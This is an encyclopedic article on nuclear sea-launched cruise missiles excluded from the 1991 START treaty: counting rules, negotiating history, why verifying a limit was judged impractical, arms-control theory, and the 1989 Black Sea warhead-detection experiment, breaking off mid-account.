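# Nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles outside the START treaty

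## The missiles and the treaty that left them out

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed by Presidents George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev on 31 July 1991, was the first agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union committed to cutting their long-range nuclear forces. It limited each country to 1,600 missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Neither total included nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs), which are jet-powered, pilotless missiles fired from ships or submarines. By 1991 both navies had a nuclear version with a range of about 2,500 km. The American government held that nobody could verify a limit on such missiles, so each side promised separately, in a declaration that was not legally binding, to deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear SLCMs.

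### Cruise missiles and ballistic missiles

START's negotiators distinguished the two main kinds of missile, ballistic and cruise, by what keeps them in the air. The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, the annex that defines the treaty's vocabulary, describes a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path. A rocket propels it upward for the first few minutes, and it then coasts in an arc that takes the longer-range types through space. A cruise missile stays up by aerodynamic lift, using wings and an engine that runs all the way to the target.

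Cruise missiles are much slower than ballistic missiles. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992), a study for the US Congress, a long-range SLCM flies at about the speed of a commercial airliner. A 2,500 km flight therefore takes close to three hours, while an intercontinental ballistic missile covers a much greater distance in about half an hour. The cruise missile is protected during this slow flight because defenders have trouble finding it. It skims the sea and then follows the contours of the land, low enough to escape most radar, and its small engine gives off little heat or noise.

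Sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) are also much smaller than submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The Soviet long-range SLCM is about 8 meters long and half a meter in diameter and weighs 1.7 metric tons at launch, according to *RK-55 Granat (SS-N-21)*, an entry in the missile database of CSIS, a Washington research institute. The American Trident I ballistic missile was 10.4 meters long and 1.9 meters in diameter, according to the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, and weighed more than 65,000 pounds (29 metric tons), about seventeen times as much. A navy has to build or convert a submarine specially to carry missiles like Trident, but an ordinary attack submarine can carry the cruise missile among its torpedoes because it fits into a standard torpedo tube.

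### TLAM-N and SS-N-21

Cruise missiles date back to the German V-1 of the Second World War. Both superpowers put anti-ship versions to sea in the 1950s, but these were bulky, inaccurate and short-ranged. The engines and guidance that a small missile needs to reach a target deep inland matured only in the late 1970s. They made possible two long-range nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles, the American TLAM-N, which was the nuclear land-attack version of the Tomahawk, and the Soviet SS-N-21, which NATO called "Sampson". The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that both had a range of roughly 2,500 to 3,000 km and might be accurate enough to destroy even a hardened missile silo. It put the production cost of a TLAM-N at about $1 million without the warhead, which is cheap for a nuclear delivery system, not counting the ship.

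Sources disagree about when the missiles entered service. The Office of Technology Assessment dated the first deployments to 1983 for the American TLAM-N and 1987 for the Soviet SS-N-21. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, production of the American warhead began in December 1983 and the missile was deployed in 1984. CSIS puts the Soviet missile in service in 1984. The 1987 date looks more likely for any sizable force, since Norris, Cochran and colleagues, who tracked nuclear arsenals from public sources, still saw no significant SS-N-21 deployments at the end of the decade.

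The size of the American stock is easier to settle. Kristensen (2013), in *US Navy Instruction Confirms Retirement of Nuclear Tomahawk Cruise Missile*, reported that the Navy originally planned 758 TLAM-Ns and built only 350. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives 367 for the warheads that the United States made for them. A third figure comes from the Navy itself. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, noticed that its published budget documents had for a few years included the number of TLAM-N warheads, apparently without anyone remarking on it, and he set the numbers out in Arms Control Wonk's *When the Navy Declassifies* (2012): between 334 and 338 for the fiscal years 1996 to 2001. So the force came to about 350 missiles, less than half the plan. (One budget also had an entry for 157 nuclear missiles "supported". Lewis could not tell whether the Navy by then held two warheads for every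 missile or had merely stopped paying for the upkeep of the rest.)

No comparable figure exists in these sources for the SS-N-21.

### What START counted

Article II of the State Department's *START Treaty* sets the central limits. They apply to heavy bombers and to two kinds of long-range missile, intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are based on land, and ballistic missiles launched from submarines (SLBMs). Seven years after the treaty entered into force, neither side could have more than 1,600 of these delivery vehicles deployed, or more than 6,000 warheads on them. At most 4,900 of those warheads could be on ballistic missiles, with tighter sublimits for mobile and very heavy ICBMs.

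The treaty's annex defines a "warhead" as a unit of account, and a counting rule determines how many units each weapon adds to the total, whatever it actually carries. For ballistic missiles, the two sides agreed on a number for each type. An American Minuteman III counted as three warheads and a Soviet SS-18 as ten. Multiplying the number of missiles of each type by the agreed figure gave the total, so nobody had to look inside every silo.

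The rule for bombers was much looser. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it could have room for up to twenty. Each of the first 180 Soviet bombers counted as eight, with room for up to sixteen. A rule that assigns a fixed number of weapons to each carrier is called an attribution rule. Under the American one, 150 bombers with up to 3,000 cruise missiles could count as 1,500 warheads. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as a single warhead, however many it held. START's negotiators could therefore accept a large gap between the counted and actual numbers of weapons, as long as the carriers could be counted.

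Governments had long verified arms control agreements by what the agreements call national technical means, a state's own intelligence collection, best known for its use of photographic satellites. SALT I, the first round of US–Soviet strategic limits in 1972, explicitly endorsed these means and barred each side from interfering with the other's. START added inspections on the ground, but many of its counting rules still depended on events that are hard to hide from above. A new silo counted once workers had dug it and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began if that came sooner. A missile submarine's launchers counted once the submarine was first put in the water.

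START did not limit SLCMs, because its submarine-launched category covered only ballistic missiles. The treaty did cover air-launched cruise missiles, through the bomber rule. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had already banned all American and Soviet ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. By the time of START, the sea was therefore the only place from which either side could deploy long-range nuclear cruise missiles without a treaty limit.

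### Neither tactical nor strategic

Nuclear SLCMs were left out of START partly because nobody was sure which negotiation they belonged to. Arms controllers usually call a nuclear weapon strategic if it can reach the enemy's homeland from far away, as ICBMs and heavy bombers can, and tactical if it is for use against enemy forces in a particular theater. Nuclear depth charges and nuclear mines are clearly tactical. The Office of Technology Assessment conceded that "tactical" has no precise definition, but noted that most people considered nuclear SLCMs tactical too, although the missiles could hit targets on land from a few thousand kilometers away.

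The Tomahawk program made it harder to sort weapons into strategic and tactical. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article (1982), the Navy planned to use one missile in strategic and tactical roles, with nuclear and conventional warheads, against ships and land targets. Robert O'Neill, introducing Huisken's monograph on cruise missiles and arms control, put long-range theater weapons of this sort in a gray area between strategic and battlefield weapons. He added that observers cannot reliably tell a missile's range or warhead, and hence its role, from its exterior, its test flights or its launch platform. The Naval Institute article also quoted a newspaper article by Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, who feared that thousands of small nuclear cruise missiles, which nobody could count, would make existing agreements obsolete and future ones impossible.

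The two navies also wanted different things from their missiles. The table shows the situation at the start of the 1990s, as the Office of Technology Assessment described it.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range nuclear SLCM | TLAM-N | SS-N-21 |
| Ships that carried it | Surface ships and attack submarines | A few submarines |
| Long-range conventional land-attack SLCM | Tomahawk, range about 1,300 km | None |
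| SLCMs with a range under 600 km | Harpoon, 110 km, conventional only | Many anti-ship types, most able to take either warhead |
| Main use | Strikes on land; a nuclear reserve | Attacks on ships, above all aircraft carrier groups |

The Soviet Union had more SLCMs overall than the United States, but nearly all of them were short-range anti-ship weapons such as the SS-N-12 and SS-N-19. It had built a class of submarines to carry such missiles and, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League, expected to fire them in large salvoes, with only a few missiles hitting. The United States led in long-range SLCMs and in the number of ships and submarines that could launch them. By 1991 the US Navy had 35 surface ships and 55 submarines able to launch some version of the Tomahawk, and it planned to increase those numbers to 99 and about 90.

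The range of missiles covered by a limit therefore determined which side would have to give something up. A limit on nuclear SLCMs with a range above 600 km would mostly affect the United States and would not affect the Soviet anti-ship force. Extending the limit to all ranges would affect much of the Soviet fleet, where the same missile might carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

### From SALT II to the Washington summit

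The dispute over cruise missiles was older than either missile. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, with equal totals for both sides. According to the American account of the talks on the Aerospace Corporation's website (2021), the delegations that met in Geneva early in 1975 to write the treaty disagreed fundamentally on whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, should count as a heavy bomber, and on what to do about cruise missiles.

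SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed on 18 June 1979, postponed a lasting decision on sea-launched cruise missiles. It came with a short protocol of temporary limits. In Article II of the State Department's *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (1979), each side undertook not to deploy cruise missiles with a range above 600 km on launchers at sea or on land. START's drafters later used the same 600 km threshold for air-launched cruise missiles, and the two governments used it again for the ceiling of 880 nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles.

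The protocol's ban had little practical value. It was to expire at the end of 1981, about two years before TLAM-N was ready, and it allowed both sides to keep testing any long-range missile with a single warhead. It also never took legal effect, because the protocol was to enter into force on the same day as the treaty, which Carter withdrew from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

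Soviet negotiators repeatedly raised nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles throughout the START talks, which opened in 1982. The Office of Technology Assessment found no definitive explanation for this preoccupation but offered several possible ones. The low-flying missiles threatened to make an elaborate and costly Soviet air defense system useless. Moscow may have feared that the American lead in the underlying technology would widen. It may also have worried about a surprise attack, since Soviet forces had difficulty tracking American submarines and might not know that a launch was coming. The study did not rank these explanations, and all of them could be true.

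According to the American chronology *Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan agreed at Reykjavik in October 1986 on limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, and agreed to limit nuclear SLCMs in a separate agreement rather than in the main treaty. The Soviet draft treaty of 31 July 1987 nonetheless included a limit of 400 nuclear SLCMs on submarines, a little over half the number the US Navy had originally planned to buy.

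The leaders met again in Washington in December 1987, where they signed the INF Treaty and issued a joint statement on the unfinished START talks. One paragraph of the statement covers SLCMs (Reagan Library, 1987). The two sides agreed to find a "mutually acceptable solution" to the question of limiting long-range nuclear SLCMs, without counting the missiles toward START's proposed limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles. They also committed to set ceilings on these missiles and to seek effective ways to verify compliance, which could include national technical means, cooperative measures and on-site inspection.

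At that point, SLCMs could still have come under a verified limit outside the totals. The statement's paragraph on SLCMs firmly excluded them from the totals but left everything else for later. The paragraph before it gave a warhead number for each of the two sides' nineteen existing types of ballistic missile, but for SLCMs the leaders had agreed on neither a number nor a way of checking one.

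## Why a limit was judged impossible to verify

The United States and the Soviet Union could count silos and missile submarines by satellite, but in 1987 neither had a comparable way to count missiles that fit into a torpedo tube. At the Washington summit they promised to look for effective verification, but the United States kept rejecting Soviet proposals to limit nuclear SLCMs until the end of the START talks, saying it could not find an acceptable way to monitor a limit.

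In arms control, monitoring means gathering evidence about what the other side is doing, and verification means judging from that evidence whether it is complying. No monitoring system catches everything, so American officials asked whether a limit was "effectively verifiable". A limit meets that standard if the monitoring state would detect, in time to respond, any violation large enough to matter militarily.

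The standard combines three questions that have different answers: whether a monitor can detect a nuclear missile deployed on a ship, whether it can find a stock the other side has hidden on land, and whether an undetected stock would make any military difference.

The fullest public treatment is the 1992 study by the Office of Technology Assessment. It summarized a classified report that the office's analysts had largely finished in July 1991 for the foreign affairs committees of Congress. The analysts considered a hypothetical treaty that banned all nuclear SLCMs but allowed conventional ones. For each stage from factory to ship, they examined what a monitor might notice and how a cheater might avoid detection.

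### One airframe, two kinds of warhead

A nuclear Tomahawk and a conventional one differ mostly at the front end, which houses the warhead and the guidance system. The Office of Technology Assessment found no outward sign of whether a factory was building an airframe for the nuclear version or the conventional one. An observer at the pier could see even less, because the Navy received all four versions of the missile sealed in containers that also served as launch tubes.

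Nuclear missiles were also a minority of the Tomahawks. According to Navy figures from before the 1991 Gulf War, there were 975 conventional land-attack Tomahawks and 527 anti-ship ones. With about 350 nuclear TLAM-Ns, a limit on nuclear missiles would have left out roughly four in five Tomahawks.

A navy might also declare a missile conventional and convert it later. A designer could allow for this by making the warhead section exchangeable or by building a conventional warhead that accepts a small nuclear component. According to the unclassified reports the analysts consulted, neither the Tomahawk nor the SS-N-21 had either feature. Converting a Tomahawk meant reworking it at the factory. Soviet anti-ship missiles that could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead would have been much easier to convert covertly.

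Among long-range missiles, the lookalike problem was therefore uneven, because the American Tomahawk had a conventional version and the Soviet SS-N-21 did not. The Soviet Union could not disguise production of the SS-N-21 as production of a permitted conventional version, and the analysts thought this might make secret production harder. This could have changed if Moscow had developed a conventional land-attack missile, and the analysts thought the Tomahawk's success in the Gulf War might encourage other countries to do so.

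### Production without a choke point

A choke point is a facility or step that every weapon of a type must pass through, which makes it a good place to count. Large ballistic missiles usually have one in the plant that joins the first-stage rocket motor to the upper stages. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk did this for the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that the INF Treaty banned, and the treaty allowed American inspectors to monitor the plant's gate. (Some ballistic missiles have no such plant. The American Peacekeeper was assembled in its silo.)

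The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a determined cheater could circumvent any test or facility on an SLCM's path from production to deployment. The best candidate for a choke point was the attachment of the nuclear warhead, because only a few facilities do this work. But a government could cheat by attaching warheads at another military base or even a civilian industrial site, though it would run a greater risk of exposure and might have less secure control of its warheads. Those risks would discourage cheating, but they would not give inspectors a place to count the missiles.

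Monitoring the declared warhead facilities would also have caused problems for the United States, because arms control treaties between the two countries gave both the same inspection rights. American technicians attached Tomahawk warheads inside naval weapon-handling areas. The analysts expected Soviet inspectors to learn more secrets there, and to disrupt more work, than those monitoring a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, under the INF Treaty.

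A ban on nuclear SLCMs would not have closed the industry that could make them, because the conventional program would have kept the airframe and engine lines running. Air-launched cruise missiles were another possible source of engines, guidance systems and perhaps warheads. START counted those missiles only through the bombers that carried them and did not limit how many either side built or stored. It also did not control the production of nuclear warheads.

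### What satellites could see

National technical means are much less useful for monitoring small missiles than for monitoring silos. An SLCM factory may look like any other light industrial plant, and the finished missile can travel in an ordinary truck or railcar. Engineers can run its engine indoors and do not have to fly it to full range to learn whether it works. Tests of a legal conventional or air-launched missile could also replace much of the testing a nuclear SLCM needs. Loading a missile onto a ship requires only a crane, and loading one onto a submarine probably looks like loading a torpedo.

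The United States chose to accept one of these gaps in monitoring. In START, both sides agreed not to deny each other the telemetry from ballistic missile tests, the radio data a missile sends back in flight. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the United States did not want the same rule for cruise missiles. This left both countries free to conceal their cruise missile telemetry.

Analysts could still use satellites to count SLCM-capable ships and submarines and their launchers, but not to determine how many of the missiles aboard were nuclear. The counts gave a rough upper bound on any violation and were the basis for proposals to limit launchers or to apply an attribution rule to each class of ship.

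### Going aboard

Finding out what was in the launchers meant sending inspectors onto ships, which the US Navy opposed for two reasons.

One obstacle was the US Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. The policy let ships visit foreign ports and enter waters that other countries had declared nuclear-free without an argument over their cargo. The Navy also believed that it reduced the threat from terrorists. A Soviet inspector who searched a ship for nuclear missiles would have learned whether it carried them, which the policy was meant to conceal.

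The other reason was that ships contain many secrets unrelated to nuclear weapons. Inspectors might learn where a ship was vulnerable, how its crew controlled damage, what mix of weapons it carried and, on a submarine, how its builders had made it quiet.

Supporters of a limit thought both objections were overstated. The Office of Technology Assessment recorded that some argued the Navy's silence did more harm than good, because it had caused friction with Australia, China and Denmark and a crisis with New Zealand, which barred ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons. They also pointed out that START would allow Soviet inspectors to count warheads on missiles at American bases, under rules that let the Americans cover sensitive parts. Portable radiation detectors might let an inspector check a launcher without opening it.

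The objection about ship secrets is stronger than the one based on the neither-confirm-nor-deny policy. That policy lost most of its purpose in September 1991, when Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off the Navy's ships, but a submarine's quieting is worth keeping secret whatever weapons it carries. START is an imperfect precedent because its inspectors count warheads on a missile whose location they already know, while an inspector looking for an SLCM might have to search a torpedo room. The analysts observed that inspections generally become much more intrusive as the weapon gets smaller.

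### Why the INF Treaty could be checked

The INF Treaty eliminated a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk, which had no choke point in its production either. But the treaty banned conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, along with all their launchers. Inspectors did not need to know what kind of warhead a missile carried, because finding a missile or launcher after the deadline proved a violation.

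The United States would not accept a similar ban at sea because it wanted to keep its conventional Tomahawks for attacks on ships and land targets. The claim that a limit on nuclear SLCMs could not be verified therefore depended on conventional SLCMs remaining legal and unlimited. If both kinds had been banned, a country could still have hidden stocks, but any SLCM seen on a ship or a test range would have been evidence of cheating.

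The Office of Technology Assessment suggested another reason the United States tolerated the risk of hidden missiles in the INF case. Soviet ground-launched cruise missiles could not reach the United States, and the Soviet Union had never deployed the one type that the treaty covered. A few hidden missiles of that type would have mattered less to Washington than missiles on submarines off the American coast.

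INF also shows how negotiators can limit what an inspection reveals. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere," then retreated as it realized what Soviet inspectors would see in American plants. Its appendix reports that the CIA recommended having no on-site inspections at all. Officials nicknamed the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit a breakfast cereal factory.

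Verification was difficult at Votkinsk because the plant made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage and left the plant in closed canisters. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the gate. It measured part of the second stage, where the missiles differed, and showed little else. The Soviet side watched the device closely and later complained that its images were several centimeters larger than the rules allowed.

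A scanner of this kind limits what an inspection reveals, but it needs a checkpoint that every missile must pass through, and there was none for SLCMs. Even if technicians could build an instrument that detected a nuclear warhead and revealed nothing else, inspectors could use it only on the missiles the other side brought to them.

### What monitoring could and could not find

The Office of Technology Assessment outlined a monitoring system that would create an artificial choke point for legal missiles. Inspectors would first check that each side's existing SLCMs were conventional. Every permitted missile would then pass through a special facility on shore, away from factories and weapon depots, where inspectors would attach a tag that nobody could copy or put a tamper-revealing seal on the canister. They would later read the tags in port or aboard ship, and a missile without one would be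 illegal whatever warhead it carried.

The tagging technology was not ready. Only one kind of tag, a paint containing reflective particles, had been fully developed and tested against attempts to defeat it. START's negotiators had considered tags for mobile ballistic missiles and rejected them.

The analysts came to three conclusions about monitoring systems that would limit or ban nuclear SLCMs while allowing conventional ones:

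- The United States could monitor day-to-day deployments on ships at sea, using a combination of measures that might require inspections aboard.
- It would have great difficulty detecting preparations for the illegal loading of nuclear SLCMs.
- No such system could detect covert stockpiles or small numbers of covert deployments, though monitoring could force a determined cheater to move these activities to clandestine facilities.

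Random inspections can catch illegal missiles among those a country declares, which is a very different problem from finding hidden ones. Suppose that a country declares 1,000 conventional SLCMs, but 100 of them are really nuclear. Inspectors pick 30 at random and use a test that never fails. The chance that the first missile is legal is 900 in 1,000, the chance that the next is also legal is 899 in 999, and so on. Multiplying the chances for all 30 picks gives about a 4% chance that every missile is legal. The inspectors therefore have about a 96% chance of finding at least one illegal missile after checking only 3% of the declared stock.

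Sampling is less likely to detect small violations. If only 10 of the 1,000 missiles are nuclear, inspectors who check 30 have about a 26% chance of finding at least one, and they would need to check about 260 to have a 95% chance.

If the country declares 1,000 missiles, all of them legal, and keeps 100 nuclear ones somewhere else, inspectors will find no violations because they sample only the declared missiles. This is true whether they check thirty missiles or all 1,000.

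Hidden missiles are easier to find once they go to sea, provided that inspectors can board the ships. If a navy put untagged nuclear missiles on five of its 50 ships able to fire SLCMs, inspectors who searched ten of the 50 at random and overlooked nothing would have about a 69% chance of finding some. Repeated inspections would raise the odds. The analysts therefore thought routine deployments were the manageable part of the problem, but their solution depended on shipboard inspections, which the Navy did not want.

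A careful cheater would therefore keep the missiles ashore until it needed them. Rapidly deploying missiles beyond a limit, from stocks built or hidden beforehand, is called breakout. Ships in port could load SLCMs within hours, though ships already at sea might not be available for days or weeks. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that no arms control treaty could prevent breakout, but that monitoring and data exchanges might make the preparations easier to notice. The number of launchers also limited how much of a large hidden stock a navy could deploy, since the same launchers had to hold its torpedoes, anti-aircraft missiles and conventional SLCMs.

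Inspections of suspect sites on land would not have helped much. Inspectors would need at least several hours to arrive, which might be enough time to remove stored missiles. Each side would probably also insist on a limited right to refuse access to its most sensitive sites. The analysts thought such inspections had only a small chance of uncovering illegal production or storage. They noted that UN inspectors were having trouble even in Iraq, which had just lost a war and faced threats of reprisal if it obstructed them.

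Accidents and informers can sometimes succeed where inspections fail. One clue to Iraq's secret uranium enrichment came from particles on the clothes of hostages Iraq had released, and a defector later confirmed the program. Coe and Vaynman add that the full extent of Iraq's concealment, including most of its biological weapons program, came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. A government cannot plan on such luck, but it can expect a potential cheater to worry about it, especially in the Soviet Union of late 1991, which had an increasingly independent press and a much weaker KGB.

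### When undetected cheating would matter

The monitoring gap mattered more the fewer other weapons each side had. A hundred hidden SLCMs would have added less than 2% to START's 6,000 warheads and about 3% to the 3,000 to 3,500 planned for START II, the follow-on agreement, but a third to a force of 300. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a few tens or even hundreds of clandestine missiles might not be alarming at START and START II levels. It expected that SLCMs would probably have to come under an explicit agreement if both sides cut their forces much further.

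Some analysts thought even a few tens of missiles were dangerous, because submarines near the American coast could fire them at command and communications centers to delay or weaken the response to a larger strike that followed. They called this a leading-edge attack. The United States had no air defense system designed specifically to detect such missiles.

Other analysts doubted that the plan was workable. Several submarines might have to reach their launch points unnoticed and coordinate their fire, and a missile launched from 500 miles away would take about an hour to arrive. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles, which START allowed, already gave Soviet planners a better way to make a surprise attack, since they could strike from much farther away with 15 minutes' warning or less. The study concluded that no plausible monitoring system could reliably detect a few illegal deployments.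 It recommended that anyone worried by them consider measures outside arms control, such as better warning systems.

Some sceptics argue that detection is not the main difficulty. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) contends that Washington is usually reluctant to confront known violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and so keeps honoring agreements that its opponents have abandoned. If this is right, a limit can formally meet the "effectively verifiable" standard and still fail, because the standard assumes the monitoring state will respond to violations. But this argument is against arms control in general. It applies to silos and bombers as much as to SLCMs, so it gives no special reason to exclude SLCMs.

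### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Coe and Vaynman have a general theory of why states so rarely agree to limit arms, and it helps in testing the American case. They model two states. One may secretly arm, and the other watches and rewards it for holding back. In any period the attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it does not succeed at once, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. The agreement creates a surplus *S*, because both sides avoid the cost of an arms race or a war. *G* is what the cheater gains from being newly armed, compared with being caught and punished, and *δ*, a number just below 1, discounts the future. The agreement can hold if

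*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because the watching state detects the attempt or because success makes the new weapons obvious.

In an example with invented numbers, *S* is 10, *λ* is 0.2, *k* is 0.5 and *δ* is almost 1. If the gain from cheating is 40, the watching state must detect about 69% of attempts in each period, but if the gain is 20, it needs to detect only 19%. The quality of monitoring that an agreement needs therefore depends heavily on the gain from cheating.

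The inequality covers both sides of the SLCM argument. American officials stressed that *τ* was low, because satellites could detect little and the nuclear missiles looked like conventional ones that were allowed. Their critics could answer that *G* was low too. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a technically advanced country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because cheating on the limit of a hundred changes the balance less. A ban on nuclear SLCMs would have set a limit of zero for one class of weapon but left each side with thousands of other warheads, so by this measure it needed less certainty than a promise of complete disarmament.

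Inspections can raise *τ*, but they may also expose secrets that help the inspecting state in an arms race or a war. If that state learns too much, it may gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but no more than the inspected state can safely allow. If deterring cheating requires more openness than that, no agreement is possible.

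Historical cases suggest that a limit is hard to verify when a weapon resembles something permitted or when inspections would expose other secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch it in the yard. They did not agree on limits for air forces, because civilian aircraft and factories could quickly turn to military use and Britain refused inspections that would have revealed how thin its defenses were. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid his weapons programs and ran his personal security. The SLCM resembles the interwar aircraft more than the battleship, since it is small and has a legal counterpart, and many of the places where inspectors would look for it hold other secrets.

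The theory is weak at explaining a particular refusal, because a government that fears for its secrets and one that simply wants to keep the weapon can both cite secrecy to reject inspections. Coe and Vaynman use internal documents to tell these motives apart, but their cases do not include SLCMs. Their appendix does note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

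Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine two features of a technology that affect the trade-off. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which determines how much an inspector might learn by accident. They expect agreements to be hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used, a combination they call the "dead zone". They coded 24 weapon technologies, some over more than one period.

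In their data, Vaynman and Volpe rate cruise missiles as easy to distinguish from civilian technology and widely used by armed forces, which implies that secrecy will be a serious but manageable obstacle. They expect states to respond by relying on their own intelligence or restricting inspections. The INF Treaty fits this expectation, since its inspections were to end after a set period, leaving each side to rely on its own intelligence.

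Vaynman and Volpe's rating reflects how easily a military technology can be distinguished from a civilian one, but the difficulty at sea was distinguishing a nuclear Tomahawk from a conventional one. Their four signs of distinguishability can be applied to that problem instead. The two versions look the same from outside, come from overlapping production and sit in the same launchers on the same ships. Only the speed of conversion helps the monitor, because a Tomahawk has to go back to the factory to be converted, and this advantage disappears for many Soviet anti-ship missiles. By these signs, nuclear SLCMs belong in or near the dead zone, which is consistent with the failure to agree on a verified limit.

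Governments can still change their minds about inspections while the weapons stay the same. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leaders, can persuade a state that expects deception to take a calculated risk on an intensively verified agreement. The Soviet Union under Gorbachev looks like an example. Evidence that Coe and Vaynman collected from memoirs and Politburo records suggests that by 1986 Soviet political leaders had decided their generals mainly wanted to hide disorder and incompetence. During the INF talks, Moscow offered to let inspectors inside its missile plants, while the American proposal would have taken them only to the gates. Coe and Vaynman think some of these offers were bluffs, but the Soviet Union did accept on-site inspections in the treaty, after refusing them on its territory for most of the Cold War.

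## What the Black Sea experiment showed about detecting warheads

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Navy let American physicists test a portable radiation detector on a nuclear warhead aboard the missile cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea. According to Fetter and von Hippel's *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead*, neither superpower had knowingly let outsiders bring such a sensitive instrument close to one of its warheads before.

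The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, organized the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The two organizations had already set up seismic stations around the Soviet and American nuclear test sites to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban. Thomas Cochran, who led the NRDC team, recalled in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that he and Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, chose warheads aboard ships as their next subject during a flight home from Nevada in 1988. The two governments had agreed at the Washington summit to run their own experiments on SLCM verification, but none had taken place.

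The director of one Soviet institute claimed that the detectors could find a warhead from kilometers away, while a joint study by American and Soviet physicists put the distance at tens of meters. Cochran thought this disagreement among Soviet scientists might have been one of Velikhov's reasons for wanting a test.

### What a warhead gives off

Nuclear warheads contain kilograms of uranium, plutonium or both. These metals are radioactive, and two kinds of radiation they emit pass through the casing and travel far enough to be useful to an inspector.

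Each radioactive isotope (a variety of an element, such as uranium-235) emits gamma rays, which resemble X-rays, at its own set of energies. A detector that measures energy precisely can identify isotopes from the peaks in a spectrum, a graph of how many rays arrived at each energy. Detectors made from a cooled germanium crystal measure energy precisely, while sodium iodide detectors are less precise but can be much larger.

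Neutrons carry less information than gamma rays because their energies do not identify their source. In a warhead they come mainly from plutonium-240, an impurity in weapons plutonium whose nuclei sometimes split on their own. Neutrons pass through most materials more easily than gamma rays do, and few occur naturally, so even a small number can stand out. Uranium emits hardly any. In the joint study's calculations, published in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a kilogram of weapons plutonium produces about 35,000 times as many neutrons as a kilogram of weapons uranium.

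Distance weakens both signals. If a warhead emits *S* particles per second in all directions, then at a distance *r* they have spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*r*². The signal equals the natural background *b*, measured in particles per square meter per second, at the distance

*r* = √(*S* / 4π*b*)

One of the study's model warheads, with a plutonium core, emits 400,000 neutrons per second. At a distance of 25 meters, its signal equals the average background at sea level, about 50 neutrons per square meter per second. An inspector can detect a signal weaker than the background by counting for longer. The signal builds up in proportion to time and the random fluctuations in proportion to the square root of time, so the detection distance grows only as the fourth root of the counting time. Counting for an hour instead of a minute extends it less than threefold.

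### Seven detectors

The *Slava* had launch tubes for 16 cruise missiles, eight on each side. The Soviet Navy emptied all but one, which held a nuclear-armed anti-ship missile that NATO called the SS-N-12 "Sandbox". The two teams brought seven detectors between them, and all but the helicopter's measured gamma rays.

| Detector | Team | Sensitive area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity germanium, portable | US | 27 cm² | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
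| Lithium-drifted germanium, portable | Soviet | 14 cm² | Added nothing to the US reading |
| Sodium iodide, portable | US | 100 cm² | Added nothing to the US reading |
| Sodium iodide, portable | Soviet | about 10 cm² | Added nothing to the US reading |
| Sodium iodide, on a ship alongside | Soviet | 2,500 cm² | Failed to detect the warhead |
| Sodium iodide "telescope", on a truck ashore | Soviet | 440 cm² | Failed to detect the warhead |
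| Helium-3 neutron counters, on helicopters | Soviet | 25,000 cm² | Located the warhead from about 76 m |

The Americans laid their germanium detector on top of the launch tube, about 73 cm from the center of the missile, at a spot directly above the warhead. Their hosts had allowed them ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. Cochran recalled that he and Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, added some setup and calibration periods before the official count began, and that they collected about 24 minutes of data in all. (Fetter and von Hippel's earlier account still gives ten.)

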